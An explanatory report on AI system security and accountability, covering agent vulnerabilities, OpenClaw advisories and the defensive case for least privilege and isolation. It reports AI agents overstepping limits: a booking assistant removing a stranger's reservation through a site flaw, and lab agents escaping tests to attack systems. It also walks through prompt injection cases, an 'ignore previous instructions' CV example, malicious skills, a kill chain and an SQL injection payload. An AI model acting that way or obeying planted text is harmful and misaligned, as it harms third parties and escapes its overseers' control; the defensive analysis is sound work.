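# Security of AI systems and accountability for their misuse

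## What do security and accountability mean for an AI system?

An AI system consists of a model and the ordinary programs, data, tools and credentials that put the model's output to use. The model is a trained network that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as a paragraph or a line of code. Securing the system means stopping people from making it do things its owner does not permit. Accountability means that, after harm has occurred, an identifiable person or organisation has to explain their conduct to someone who can judge it and impose a penalty.

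Security and accountability are older concerns than AI, but they have become pressing for AI systems because many of these systems now take actions as well as answer questions. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition, in which an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The tools may send email, change files or spend money.

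### One request, step by step

Staff at a hypothetical kitchen equipment wholesaler use an AI assistant that reads the firm's mail, looks up orders, issues refunds and pays suppliers. An employee tells the assistant that a customer's mixer arrived broken and asks it to issue a refund.

The wholesaler's software puts that sentence into a longer text with standing instructions, the customer's order history and a description of each tool. It sends this text to the company that runs the model, along with an API key, a secret string that identifies the wholesaler as a paying customer. The model returns a line in a fixed format that names the refund tool, the order and the amount. The payment company sends the customer €480 only after the wholesaler's software reads that line and contacts it with the wholesaler's own credentials.

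The software then adds the result to a running list of messages and passes the whole list back to the model. According to Pirch and colleagues, agents of this type repeat the loop until the model signals that the task is complete or the software reaches a step limit. The employee reads "Refund sent". The full transcript also contains the tool calls, their results and the model's intermediate text, and the software's settings determine how much of that the employee can see.

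Four parties are involved. The developer trained the model. The provider, often the same company, runs it and sells access to it. The deployer is the wholesaler, which built the model into a working assistant, and the user is the employee. The EU's AI Act uses "provider" differently. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the Act separates model providers, system providers and deployers, so a firm that builds a product on somebody else's model can also be a "provider".

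| Step | Who controls it | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| The request | The employee | The employee, the wholesaler and the provider |
| The full text for the model | The wholesaler, within the provider's rules | The wholesaler and the provider; the employee seldom |
| The model's output | The developer through training, the provider through settings and filters | The provider and the wholesaler |
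| The tool call | The wholesaler, which grants the permissions | The wholesaler and the payment company |
| The refund | The payment company | The payment company, the wholesaler and the customer |

The parties involved change from one row to the next. Only the wholesaler appears in the last column of every row, and it cannot look inside the model. The provider can see the line that requests a refund and any result the wholesaler's software reports back, but not the transfer itself. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) uses a customer-service chatbot to make the same point, that each party can generally see and control only the components it manages. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calls this limit the "accountability horizon", a term it takes from earlier work by Cobbe and colleagues. The limit lies roughly where a party's own contracts end.

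Even an AI system's instructions come from several parties. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) describes a "prompt stack" in which the provider's rules take priority over the deployer's instructions, which take priority over the user's. An output can therefore result from a combination of instructions that no single party has read in full.

### Three kinds of event

Suppose a wholesaler's AI assistant reads an invoice containing a line in white type on a white background. The line says that the supplier's bank details have changed and tells the reader to update them and pay today. The assistant treats this as an instruction and sends the money to a stranger. This attack on an AI system is called prompt injection. The attacker places text where a model will read it so that the model follows the attacker's instructions.

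Next, a clerk in the accounts department asks the same assistant to write two hundred messages to customers, each pretending to come from that customer's bank. This is misuse. Nobody has broken into anything, the assistant works as its makers built it, and the victims are outside the firm.

Finally, a manager tells the assistant to get the late deliveries out by Friday. The assistant cancels other firms' bookings to free a van, which it can do because the courier's booking site does not check who is cancelling a slot. We call this unordered harm because nobody attacked the assistant or asked for the harm.

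A similar case came to light in Australia in August 2026. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), a man asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. The assistant found a flaw in the booking system and reserved places months beyond the normal limit. When he asked it to move him up a waiting list, it found that the system let one user cancel another's reservation and used this to remove a stranger. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government agency responsible for cyber security, pointed out that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the assistant could not undo it.

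The distinction matters because it affects who, if anyone, has done wrong. In an attack on an AI system, the wrongdoer is an outsider and the deployer is a victim, though perhaps a careless one. In misuse, the wrongdoer is the user. When a system causes harm that nobody ordered, there may be no wrongdoer, only parties who could have prevented it.

Other classifications divide these cases differently. The draft Cyber AI Profile from NIST, the US standards institute, has one heading for securing AI components and another for thwarting attacks that use AI, but none for harm that no one ordered. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) sorts cases by the intentions of whoever deployed the agent, so the hijacked assistant and the overzealous one both count as unintentional harm. This suits the paper's purpose of tracing an agent to the account behind it, but it leaves out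 the attacker who wrote the invoice, who matters in deciding who should answer for the harm.

The kinds can also overlap. An intruder who hijacks the wholesaler's assistant and uses it to send the fake bank messages has both attacked an AI system and misused it against other people.

### What security covers

The US Code, as published by GovInfo, defines information security by three properties. Confidentiality means maintaining authorised limits on who may see information. Integrity means guarding information against improper change or destruction, and includes being able to show who took an action so that they cannot later deny it. Availability means that those entitled to information can get it promptly and reliably.

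A stranger who gets the wholesaler's assistant to reveal the customer list breaches confidentiality. The doctored invoice breaches integrity, and flooding the assistant with requests until it stalls breaches availability. In slides for NIST, Vassilev adapts these three categories to the model itself, where an attacker may cause incorrect output, learn something about the training data, or cut off access.

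Misuse does not fit this scheme well. The same statute counts a violation of acceptable-use policies as a security "incident", so the wholesaler could classify the clerk's conduct as one. But the assistant still answers on time, and its data stay private and intact. A company could protect all three properties of its own system and still provide the means to defraud someone else.

An AI system's exposure to attack depends largely on what its owner has connected to it. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, sorts attackers by their access. Some can only plant material that the agent may later retrieve, some can type into it directly, and some can reach the model or its memory from inside. A simple chatbot offers one route, from the user's input to the model's output. Memory, tools and outside documents each open more, and the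 survey describes a general trade-off between flexibility and security. The wholesaler's assistant is useful because it reads mail from strangers and can pay bills, and the invoice exploits both abilities.

Ordinary computer security still applies to AI. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber agencies from five countries advise organisations to handle AI within their existing security frameworks, because AI systems run on software, hardware and networks and face many of the same threats as other computer systems.

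### Where the model runs

The wholesaler rents its model, but it could instead download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy, and run it on its own server. The choice changes who holds the evidence and who can intervene.

With a hosted model, every call goes to the provider's computers. Chocron and colleagues assume that the provider keeps a log of each call's input, output, time, session and account for a limited time. The provider can also refuse requests and slow down or close accounts. When an operator runs a model on its own machines, outside parties may have no log and cannot switch the model off. The developer can influence the model only through what it built into the parameters before release, and anyone who holds the parameters can retrain them.

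Whether an open-weight model has a provider depends on whose computer runs it. Companies such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI run open-weight models for customers, and those calls are also tied to an account. Chocron and colleagues argue that even malicious operators mostly choose hosted models, because they are convenient and offer the strongest capabilities. This argument weakens as the models people can run themselves improve.

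### Five conditions of accountability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a work in public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain its conduct to the forum, the forum can question the actor and judge its answer, and the actor may face consequences. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) finds all of these elements in the Magna Carta of 1215. Under the charter, the barons elected twenty-five of their number. Any four of the twenty-five could take a complaint to the king, and the twenty-five could enforce redress by arms.

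Transparency alone is not accountability, since an organisation can publish information that nobody in particular examines. Scholars have disagreed about whether penalties belong in the definition. Kun writes, "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." Bovens includes the possibility of consequences, even informal ones, and even if the forum never imposes them.

Bovens was writing about ministers and public bodies, which have names and keep files. With AI systems neither is a given. Security engineers use the word "accountability" for this part of the problem: in definitions that NIST collects, it is the property that lets one trace an action to a single entity. Putting the two traditions together, and making explicit the yardstick that any judgement needs, gives five conditions:

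1. an identifiable actor;
2. a record of what the actor did;
3. a standard to judge it by;
4. a body that can judge;
5. a sanction that reaches the actor.

All five have to hold at once, and the wholesaler's troubles offer a way for each to fail.

Accountability starts with identifying who acted. Customers who receive the clerk's messages see an unfamiliar sender, the provider sees an account in the wholesaler's name, and the wholesaler sees a login that six people share. Chocron and colleagues attribute the difficulty to evidence being held by different parties, citing the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by an agent from an OpenAI evaluation. Hugging Face contained the attack while OpenAI separately noticed anomalies in its evaluation, and the source became clear only when the two investigations connected. Chocron and colleagues accept that investigators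 can solve single cases with platform records, financial trails and legal process, but they worry about the volume of cases. Verifiable identities for agents might help, but the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged such schemes too new to assess.

There can also be too many actors, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. The developer's training, the wholesaler's permissions, the manager's loose instruction and the courier's own careless website all contributed to the courier's lost bookings. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that a risk may arise only when such parts interact, and proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. Bovens observes that a forum can often avoid this problem by holding the whole organisation to account, but that is less helpful when the actors belong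 to three firms rather than one.

Even when the actor is known, there may be no usable record of what happened. If the wholesaler logs payments but not the mail that the assistant read beforehand, investigators may never find the hidden line in the invoice. Rerunning the request is weak evidence of what happened, because an agent can act differently on an identical prompt. A full log can also mislead. In one scenario from the six agencies, an attacker compromises a minor tool connected to a procurement agent and approves payments under the agent's trusted identity, and the audit logs look legitimate. Conversely, a complete record may not identify who acted. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) observes that one can watch an anonymous actor in every detail and still have no defendant.

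The standard is harder to define. A claim of negligence, meaning harm through a failure to take reasonable care, depends on questions such as whether the wholesaler should have required a second approval before the assistant changed a supplier's bank details. The six agencies recommend agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out an assistant that pays suppliers, but their advice is not binding by itself. A standard also can't demand the maximum of every quality, since Vassilev's slides list accuracy and resistance to attack among those that trade off against each other. In the gym case, the user and the sequence of events were known, yet TNW's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* found little settled law for deciding whether responsibility lay with the user, the makers of the agent software, the model company or the gym.

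Accountability also requires somebody with the power to judge. After the clerk's fraud, the provider may review the account, but it applies its own terms of service and need not give the cheated customers a hearing. A court could hear them if they can name a defendant within its jurisdiction. Kun wrote in 2025 that neither market pressure nor law was strong enough to make AI products reliably accountable, and contrasted these products with cars, which must pass inspection.

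Sanctions can be easy to evade. The wholesaler can dismiss the clerk and the provider can close the account, but the clerk can open another under a new name or download an open-weight model, which needs no account. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) extends the problem to agents with no identifiable owner. Such an agent could copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as the people behind a failed business start a "phoenix company" to escape its liabilities. Punishing the assistant that cancelled the courier's bookings would achieve even less, since it has no money to forfeit. One remedy in the same paper is to require agents to carry registered capital or insurance, so that there is money to compensate injured parties.

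## Which old software weaknesses do AI systems inherit?

In the wholesaler's assistant, conventional programs check who sent a message, store the passwords, pass commands to the computer and write the log. Old weaknesses get into such a system in four ways. Programmers make familiar mistakes in the code around the model, or they install a component that is already flawed or malicious. A model may write insecure code that ends up in a product. Designers may also repeat an error that earlier designers corrected decades ago.

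### Mistakes in the code around the model

OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant first released in November 2025, has an unusually full public record of such mistakes. It runs on the user's own computer with a hosted or local model, and it can run commands, read files, control a browser and exchange messages through services such as Telegram and Slack. People filed 470 security advisories against it between 31 January and 15 April 2026, and *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts them by component. About half concerned either the gateway, a control program that connects all the other parts, or the adapters that receive messages from outside services. Another 16.4% concerned the filter that decides which commands may run. Only 2.3% concerned the text that the model reads.

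The adapters had an elementary flaw in access control, the part of a program that decides who may do what. An OpenClaw owner can list the people whose messages the assistant will accept. The chat service Nextcloud Talk gives each user a permanent identifier and a display name that the user can change. OpenClaw accepted a match on either, so a stranger could get in by adopting a listed person's display name. Thirteen advisories describe this kind of mistake in adapters for Telegram, Discord, iMessage and other services. The mistake recurred because each adapter had its own check. For Nextcloud Talk and Telegram, the developers fixed it by deleting the comparison with the changeable name.

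Command injection is just as old. It happens when a program builds a command from text that someone else supplied, and the computer runs part of that text as a separate command. The vulnerability database GCVE (2026) lists a case in an OpenClaw extension for Windows, which passed such text to the system's command interpreter whenever its normal way of starting a program failed. Another entry describes a service for watching OpenClaw's isolated browser that required no password. A third describes a fault that let people without administrator rights switch phone channels on and off from outside. None of these faults depends on how a language model works.

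Users and developers report similar problems. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,*, examined 162 Reddit posts and 180 developer reports about OpenClaw and found signs of 521 weaknesses. Access control accounted for 35.3% of them, exposure of sensitive data for 18.4% and various kinds of injection for 16.7%. One user complained that the assistant kept logins, bank tokens and keys in plain text files. Another said it had sent messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. The researchers did not check whether an attacker could exploit each reported weakness.

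Counts of OpenClaw's vulnerabilities vary widely. In April 2026 Pirch and colleagues found over 100 entries in the CVE list, the public register of known software flaws, including 5 critical and 41 of high severity. Two public trackers have since listed 680 and 992. *ASTELD* (2026), which proposes a way of classifying agents, attributes such gaps to different rules for grouping records. Neither tracker shows any OpenClaw flaw in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. But *ASTELD* cites reports of more than 500,000 OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet, over 15,000 of which an attacker could take over through known flaws. OpenClaw's long list of flaws doesn't prove that less famous agents are safer, because the project attracted many security researchers within weeks of becoming popular.

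Research on agents has concentrated on attacks through a model's input, such as prompt injection. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. About 66% dealt with these attacks, and 4.7% with tool misuse, code injection and escapes from isolation. OpenClaw's advisories show the opposite emphasis, but they probably understate the danger from planted text, because an advisory normally describes a fault that a programmer can repair, and no particular line of code causes a model to obey instructions in a stranger's email. Suwansathit and colleagues point out that a model under an attacker's influence can make a tool call that looks legitimate to the command filter.

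### Components from other people

Every AI system depends on libraries, collections of code that other people write and maintain. A flaw in a library, or a hostile update to it, reaches every product that includes the library, and the library's code runs with that product's permissions. Model files bring a similar risk. Some formats, such as those based on Python's pickle, can store instructions for rebuilding an object as well as its data, so loading a downloaded model may run whatever code its uploader put there. A format that holds only numbers and labels, such as safetensors, prevents this.

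Agents add another kind of component, the skill, which consists of written instructions for a task, sometimes with programs attached. The agent's software places these instructions in the model's input. Pirch and colleagues count over a million skills in online marketplaces. OpenClaw gives a skill's text the same authority as instructions from the agent's owner, and Suwansathit and colleagues found that it did not check a digital signature to verify the skill's source or whether anyone had altered it.

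Suwansathit and colleagues traced one malicious skill that posed as a source of stock prices. Its text listed a helper program, which was actually malware, as something the user had to install first. The assistant passed this on as a routine requirement. A user who followed the advice ran the malware themselves, so OpenClaw's command filter didn't check it. Scanning the skill's own files would have found nothing executable, because the malware was hosted on other websites. Trojan horses are much older than AI, but here the victim hears about the download from an assistant they already trust. According to Pirch and colleagues, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal had documented hundreds of malicious skills by February 2026.

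### Code written by models

Models learn to program from published code, including its mistakes. People who request code also tend to describe what the program should do but not what it must never allow, so the result can work exactly as requested and still be unsafe.

Ordinary tests may not catch the problem. OpenClaw's test suite checked that the Telegram adapter accepted messages from a listed username, although a Telegram username can be transferred to a different person. The test passed, and Suwansathit and colleagues note that the project treated the behavior as a feature. After the repair, the developers reversed the test to require the adapter to block the message. If someone had asked a model to rewrite the adapter before the repair and keep every test passing, the model would have had to preserve the flaw.

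Agents also leave less time to catch bad code before it does damage. A programmer who gets a function from a chatbot can read it, and a colleague can review it, before anyone runs it. An agent with access to a command line may write a script and run it moments later, with all the permissions its owner has granted. Pirch and colleagues add that OpenClaw-style agents can modify their own code, so a mistake may remain after the task that led to it. Only 3.5% of the papers in Hossain and colleagues' review were about the security of code execution.

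Models can also help find such flaws. The Cloud Security Alliance's *what claude mythos reveals about the future of cybersecurity* recommends running current models over an organisation's own code and proposed changes as a first pass. It also advises organisations to keep staff who understand the system, warning that defenders who lose that understanding are in a fragile position.

### What operating systems already do

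Early computers ran one program at a time. When several users and programs began to share a machine, engineers had to stop them from reading each other's data and overwriting each other's work. Three principles came out of that experience. Least privilege gives each part of a system only the rights its task requires. Isolation keeps one part's data and faults from reaching the others. Privilege separation divides a program so that the part handling untrusted input lacks the rights to do serious damage.

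Pirch and colleagues argue that designers of agents are facing the same problems again, and they match the parts of an agent to those of an operating system:

| Agent | Operating system | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Model | User | Asks for actions; nobody should trust it blindly |
| Agent runtime (the software that runs the loop) | Kernel (the core of the system) | Stands between requests and resources |
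| Tools | System calls | Offer fixed functions, such as writing a file |
| Skills | Programs | Combine those functions to do a task |
| Model's input text | Memory | Holds working data for a short time |
| Files | Storage | Keep data between tasks |
| Gateway | Network connection | Carries messages in and out |
| Timed triggers | Scheduler | Start work at set times |

In this comparison, the model is like a user who might be tricked. An operating system has to stay secure even when a user opens a malicious attachment, and Pirch and colleagues want an agent's runtime to stay secure whatever the model outputs.

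In one example, a single message, "Document the weather forecast for next week in a spreadsheet," passes through the loop. An operating system would have something to check at every stage.

1. The message reaches the gateway, which looks up whether the sender may talk to the agent. This corresponds to logging in, and agents generally do have a check here.
2. The runtime gathers the user's location from memory, the chat history and descriptions of the tools, and joins them to the request in one text. An operating system would check which of these data the task may read.
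3. The model returns a call to the weather tool, and the runtime executes it. Here the check would cover both the right to use this function and the right to contact this address.
4. The runtime adds the forecast to the list of messages that already holds the instructions. An operating system can mark an area of memory as data, which the processor will then refuse to run as code.
5. The model calls the spreadsheet tool with a file name and the figures. The kernel would check whether the caller may write to that file.
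6. The runtime sends its answer through the gateway and keeps a record of the task. An operating system can let a program add to a log while preventing it from deleting entries.

Many current agents handle these points with instructions in the prompt, which later text can override, or with checks that run in the same program and with the same permissions as the code they are supposed to restrict.

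Pirch and colleagues attacked four agents to see how much this matters. OpenClaw was the baseline. IronClaw is a rewrite with security as a main aim, Nanobot has a deliberately small codebase, and NemoClaw, made by Nvidia, runs OpenClaw inside a closed container. The researchers assumed that attackers knew the source code and default settings but had no direct access to the computer. In eleven of the sixteen attacks, the attacker messaged the agent as one of its permitted users, and in the other five the attacker worked through a skill. The researchers restored a clean copy of the machine before each test and watched for the forbidden event from inside the host's operating system. They counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of three attempts.

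The table gives the number of successful attacks out of those that applied to each agent.

| Protection under attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over tools and new code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Isolation between users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandboxing of the agent's code, settings and secrets | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
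| Limits on messages and web access | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Protection of logs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| All attacks | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

All four agents let one user obtain another user's secret and sent unsolicited messages to third parties on an attacker's instruction. Nobody had built protection against either. Leaking secrets matters most when several people share an agent, as at the wholesaler, and much less when only one person can message it.

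Sandboxing, which confines a program to a restricted view of the computer, did best. Nanobot's sandbox withstood all five attacks, although users have to switch it on. IronClaw and NemoClaw each let one attack through because of a small mistake, and OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, stopped none. Other differences between the products could account for part of the result, because Pirch and colleagues did not add a missing protection to an agent and repeat the attacks. The closest comparison is between OpenClaw and NemoClaw, which is OpenClaw with a container around it. The container cut the number of successful sandboxing attacks from five to one, but all five attacks on isolation between users and skills still worked.

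The choice of model also mattered, perhaps more than Pirch and colleagues acknowledge. Their main tests used an open-weight Qwen model. When they ran OpenClaw with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and didn't reword the attacks, only five of the sixteen succeeded. With IronClaw, the same model retrieved another user's secret but redacted it in the reply. Pirch and colleagues respond that a simple rewording overcame a similar refusal by one of Google's models, and that refusals are not a reliable barrier. That seems right as a design principle, since an attacker can keep trying new wordings. But OpenClaw's result of sixteen out of sixteen still depended on a model that complied with the attacks, as well as on the software.

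Some of these failures have known remedies. A runtime could give each tool only the data it needs, fix the list of approved tools in advance, restrict outgoing connections and keep logs that the agent cannot alter. OpenClaw's users give similar advice. Of the 543 pieces of advice that Akhond and colleagues collected, 27% concerned least privilege and 17% isolation. One user suggested giving the agent its own GitHub credential that only lets it propose changes. Permission requests are a weaker remedy, because people who see too many of them start approving everything.

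The fourth stage of the weather request has no such remedy. A processor can block data from running as code, but current models receive instructions and data as one stream of language and cannot reliably distinguish them. Pirch and colleagues consider this weakness part of the present design and recommend containing its effects from outside the model.

The wholesaler could contain the attack by splitting the assistant in two. One part would read suppliers' mail but could only fill in a form, and the other could make payments but would never see the mail. The hidden line in the doctored invoice might still put a false account number on the form, but a few lines of ordinary code could compare it with the number on file and stop the payment.

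### Were the laboratories' failures ordinary ones?

During 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of security tests and onto the open internet, in one case breaking into Hugging Face. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) attributes the failures at OpenAI and Anthropic to faulty test environments, not to models outsmarting the people in charge of them. He argues that cybersecurity standards that are years old would have prevented the failures. He takes no position on how dangerous the newest models are, because he thinks the laboratories should have done the same things either way. He suggests that Congress could require companies to report such incidents.

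The known facts about the tests support him. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in August that incidents at the three companies involved the same contractor, the testing firm Irregular. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, later said that the isolation controls had not been set up for the tests and that the firm corrected this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*. Any security auditor would recognise this kind of configuration error. It also makes accountability easier, because the firm and the omission can be identified and the relevant standard already existed.

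Two former security officials make similar arguments. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, quotes Matt Hartman, formerly of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, who says companies can monitor agents, restrict their permissions and detect unusual behaviour. Ciaran Martin, who led Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, rejects a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Martin says Amodei does not explain how the attack would work, how the swarm would persist or how it would escape the police.

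Thallam's account of one contractor's mistake seems a weaker explanation for the number of incidents. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of them. But some may turn out to be trivial, and one badly configured environment could produce thousands of incidents over thousands of test runs.

A stronger objection is that a missing barrier does not explain everything that happened. Most programs would never have used an accidental internet connection, but these agents did, and some attacked other people's systems. Greater capability therefore makes an ordinary mistake more harmful, even where the way to prevent it stays the same. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that older defences can fail against agents that keep a memory and use tools over many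 steps, because a small early compromise can grow into the failure of a whole task. The results for IronClaw and NemoClaw are consistent with this, since each had a sound sandbox with one small gap. A more capable attacker, human or AI, should find such gaps sooner.

It is still unclear whether well-built defences would hold against the most capable models. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos model, it succeeded against weakly defended systems that had no active defenders or detection tools. The institute said it could not yet tell whether Mythos would beat hardened systems. The Alliance concludes that logging, controlling access and quickly fixing known flaws still bring the highest return.

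Amodei argues that more intelligent models are better at deceiving tests and may appear safe while having serious problems. Klain (2026) quotes this passage in *Death by a Thousand Prompts* and criticises it for sidestepping the companies' responsibility for deploying the models. Isolation limits what a model can reach during a test, but it cannot show whether the model will behave the same way after release.

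Thallam's diagnosis therefore fits testing better than everyday use. A laboratory can run many tests without an internet connection, and it is clearly at fault if it fails to cut the connection. The wholesaler cannot cut its assistant off from incoming mail and payments without making it useless. Hartman accepts that controls will make agents somewhat slower and less capable. Someone has to decide how much of a deployed agent's usefulness to give up, and the old standards do not specify how much.

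## Why is prompt injection harder to fix than earlier flaws?

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack on databases that programmers have long known how to prevent completely. That fix works because a database can keep instructions separate from data. Current language models cannot do this reliably, so most defences against prompt injection make attacks less likely to succeed without ruling them out.

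### A database query and a CV

Suppose the wholesaler's website lets customers look up their orders by surname. A careless programmer builds each query in SQL, the usual language for databases, by pasting whatever the customer types between two quotation marks. A customer called Meyer produces this query:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'Meyer'
```

A hostile visitor types `x' OR '1'='1` in place of a name, and the query becomes:

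```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'x' OR '1'='1'
```

In this attack, called SQL injection, the visitor's first quotation mark ends the name early, so the database treats the rest of the input as part of the query. The condition that one equals one is true for every row in the table, so the visitor receives every customer's orders.

A parameterised query prevents it. The program first sends the query with a placeholder where the name belongs:

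```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?
```

The database works out the structure of the query from this line alone. It receives the visitor's text separately, as a value to compare with the names on file. If the visitor enters `x' OR '1'='1`, the database looks for a customer with that name and finds none. The visitor's wording can't change the query, because the database never interprets the value as part of it.

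In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C compares this with a recruiter's AI system. The software tells a model to score whether a CV meets the firm's requirements, and adds each candidate's CV to that instruction. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview.

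The software turns the whole text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, given all the tokens so far, and repeats this until the answer is complete. The recruiter's instruction and the candidate's hidden line both enter that calculation as tokens. Developers can put markers around the CV and train the model to treat everything between them as data, but the markers are tokens too. Training only makes the model tend to treat the marked text as data, whereas the database's code keeps commands and data separate.

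The two tasks also use the untrusted text differently. A database can look up a name without understanding it, but the recruiter wants the CV's content to affect the result. Ten years in a commercial kitchen, for example, should raise the score. The model therefore has to let some of the candidate's words change its output while ignoring others, and it can tell them apart only by their meaning.

According to David C, SQL injection was first described in the 1990s, peaked around 2010, and became rare only after a decade of breaches had led to better defaults. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their applications. This time there is no equivalent of the parameterised query to adopt.

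### The confused deputy

David C argues that developers should treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and stop treating prompt injection as a form of code injection. The phrase builds on a 1988 paper by the programmer Norm Hardy about a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run.

Hardy's compiler ran on a shared computer, and users could name a file for its debugging information. The compiler also had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The same directory held the billing records. When one user named the billing file for the debugging information, the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and the system didn't check whose request the compiler was carrying out.

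The classic fix is a capability, a reference that combines the name of a resource with the right to use it. Instead of typing a file name, the user gives the compiler a capability for a file that the user may write to. The compiler uses the user's capability to write debugging information and its own to write the statistics. A user who has no capability for the billing file can't give one to the compiler. This works because the compiler's code keeps the two capabilities in separate places, and its programmer decided in advance which operation uses which.

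Nothing inside a language model keeps text from different sources separate. Suppose a wholesaler's assistant receives a request from an employee, who is allowed to order payments, and an invoice from a stranger, who is not. If the assistant then outputs a call to the payment tool, that call does not record whether the employee's text or the stranger's led to it, so the software cannot tell whose permissions to apply. In practice, it applies the assistant's own permissions, which cover everything the wholesaler has allowed the assistant to do.

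David C concludes that organisations should treat prompt injection as a risk that remains after every precaution. They should assume that an attacker who can get text into the model can use any tool the model can call. One design rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Under this rule, the wholesaler's assistant would have only a stranger's rights after opening a stranger's email, so it couldn't pay even a genuine invoice. David C suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

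This argument is based on how current models work, and David C states the central claim cautiously, saying that injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. OpenAI made a similar admission the same month. Some researchers are trying to build the missing distinction between instructions and data into the network by encoding them differently. Even if they succeed, the recruiter's problem remains, because a CV has to be able to affect its own score.

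### From planted text to a working attack

Injected SQL mostly harms the database. Planted text can misuse whatever the AI system has permission to do, and an image or a sound recording can carry it as well. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, argue that attackers now use it the way they use malicious software, and they call the result promptware. They divide an attack into seven stages, which could run as follows at the wholesaler:

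1. Initial access: the hidden line in the invoice enters the model's input.
2. Privilege escalation: the line gets the model to do something that its training or its standing instructions forbid.
3. Reconnaissance: the model looks up which files and tools it can reach.
4. Persistence: the text stays somewhere the assistant will read again, such as the mailbox or the assistant's long-term memory.
5. Command and control: the assistant keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker.
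6. Lateral movement: the assistant passes the text on, for example in outgoing mail.
7. Action on the objective: the assistant sends money or the customer list to the attacker.

Brodt and colleagues applied this scheme to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. None of the three cases from 2023 reached four stages, but seven of the 12 from 2024 did, as did 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. That makes 22, although the paper's abstract gives the total as "at least twenty-one". No case went beyond five stages.

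The growth in permissions explains much of this. Early targets were chatbots that could do little except reply, while seven of the 21 most recent cases involved coding assistants, which can run programs and often hold passwords and keys. In March 2024 researchers demonstrated Morris II, a piece of text that copied itself from one email assistant to another. Attackers kept remote control through prompts alone in only two of the 36 cases. In others, they got the assistant to run conventional malware and then no longer needed the model.

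These figures show what attacks can do better than how often they do it. Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, many of them demonstrations by security researchers, who have a strong incentive to look for longer chains. Their definition of persistence is also generous, since it includes an email that sits in a mailbox until the assistant retrieves it. This is partly why EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft's Copilot, reaches four stages. The wholesaler's invoice would also reach four stages if the assistant had standing orders not to change bank details.

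An attack with more stages does not necessarily do more harm. The first case with a direct financial loss, in November 2024, took only three stages. Someone persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to transfer $47,000 in cryptocurrency. Its makers had publicly challenged people to try this.

The scheme is more useful for deciding where to put defences. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026) at Harvard, where co-author Bruce Schneier is an affiliate, the advice is to assume that planted text will get in and to block the later steps of the attack. For example, a company could require approval before anything enters the assistant's long-term memory, or stop the assistant from fetching text from unknown websites.

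### Detection and training

Many defences still try to stop the attack at the first or second stage. A detector, usually a second, smaller model, reads incoming text and blocks anything that resembles an injection. Training uses many examples to teach the main model to ignore planted instructions. Both can reduce the share of attacks that succeed, but neither can guarantee that a given attack will fail, because both rely on a model responding correctly to text that nobody has tried on it before.

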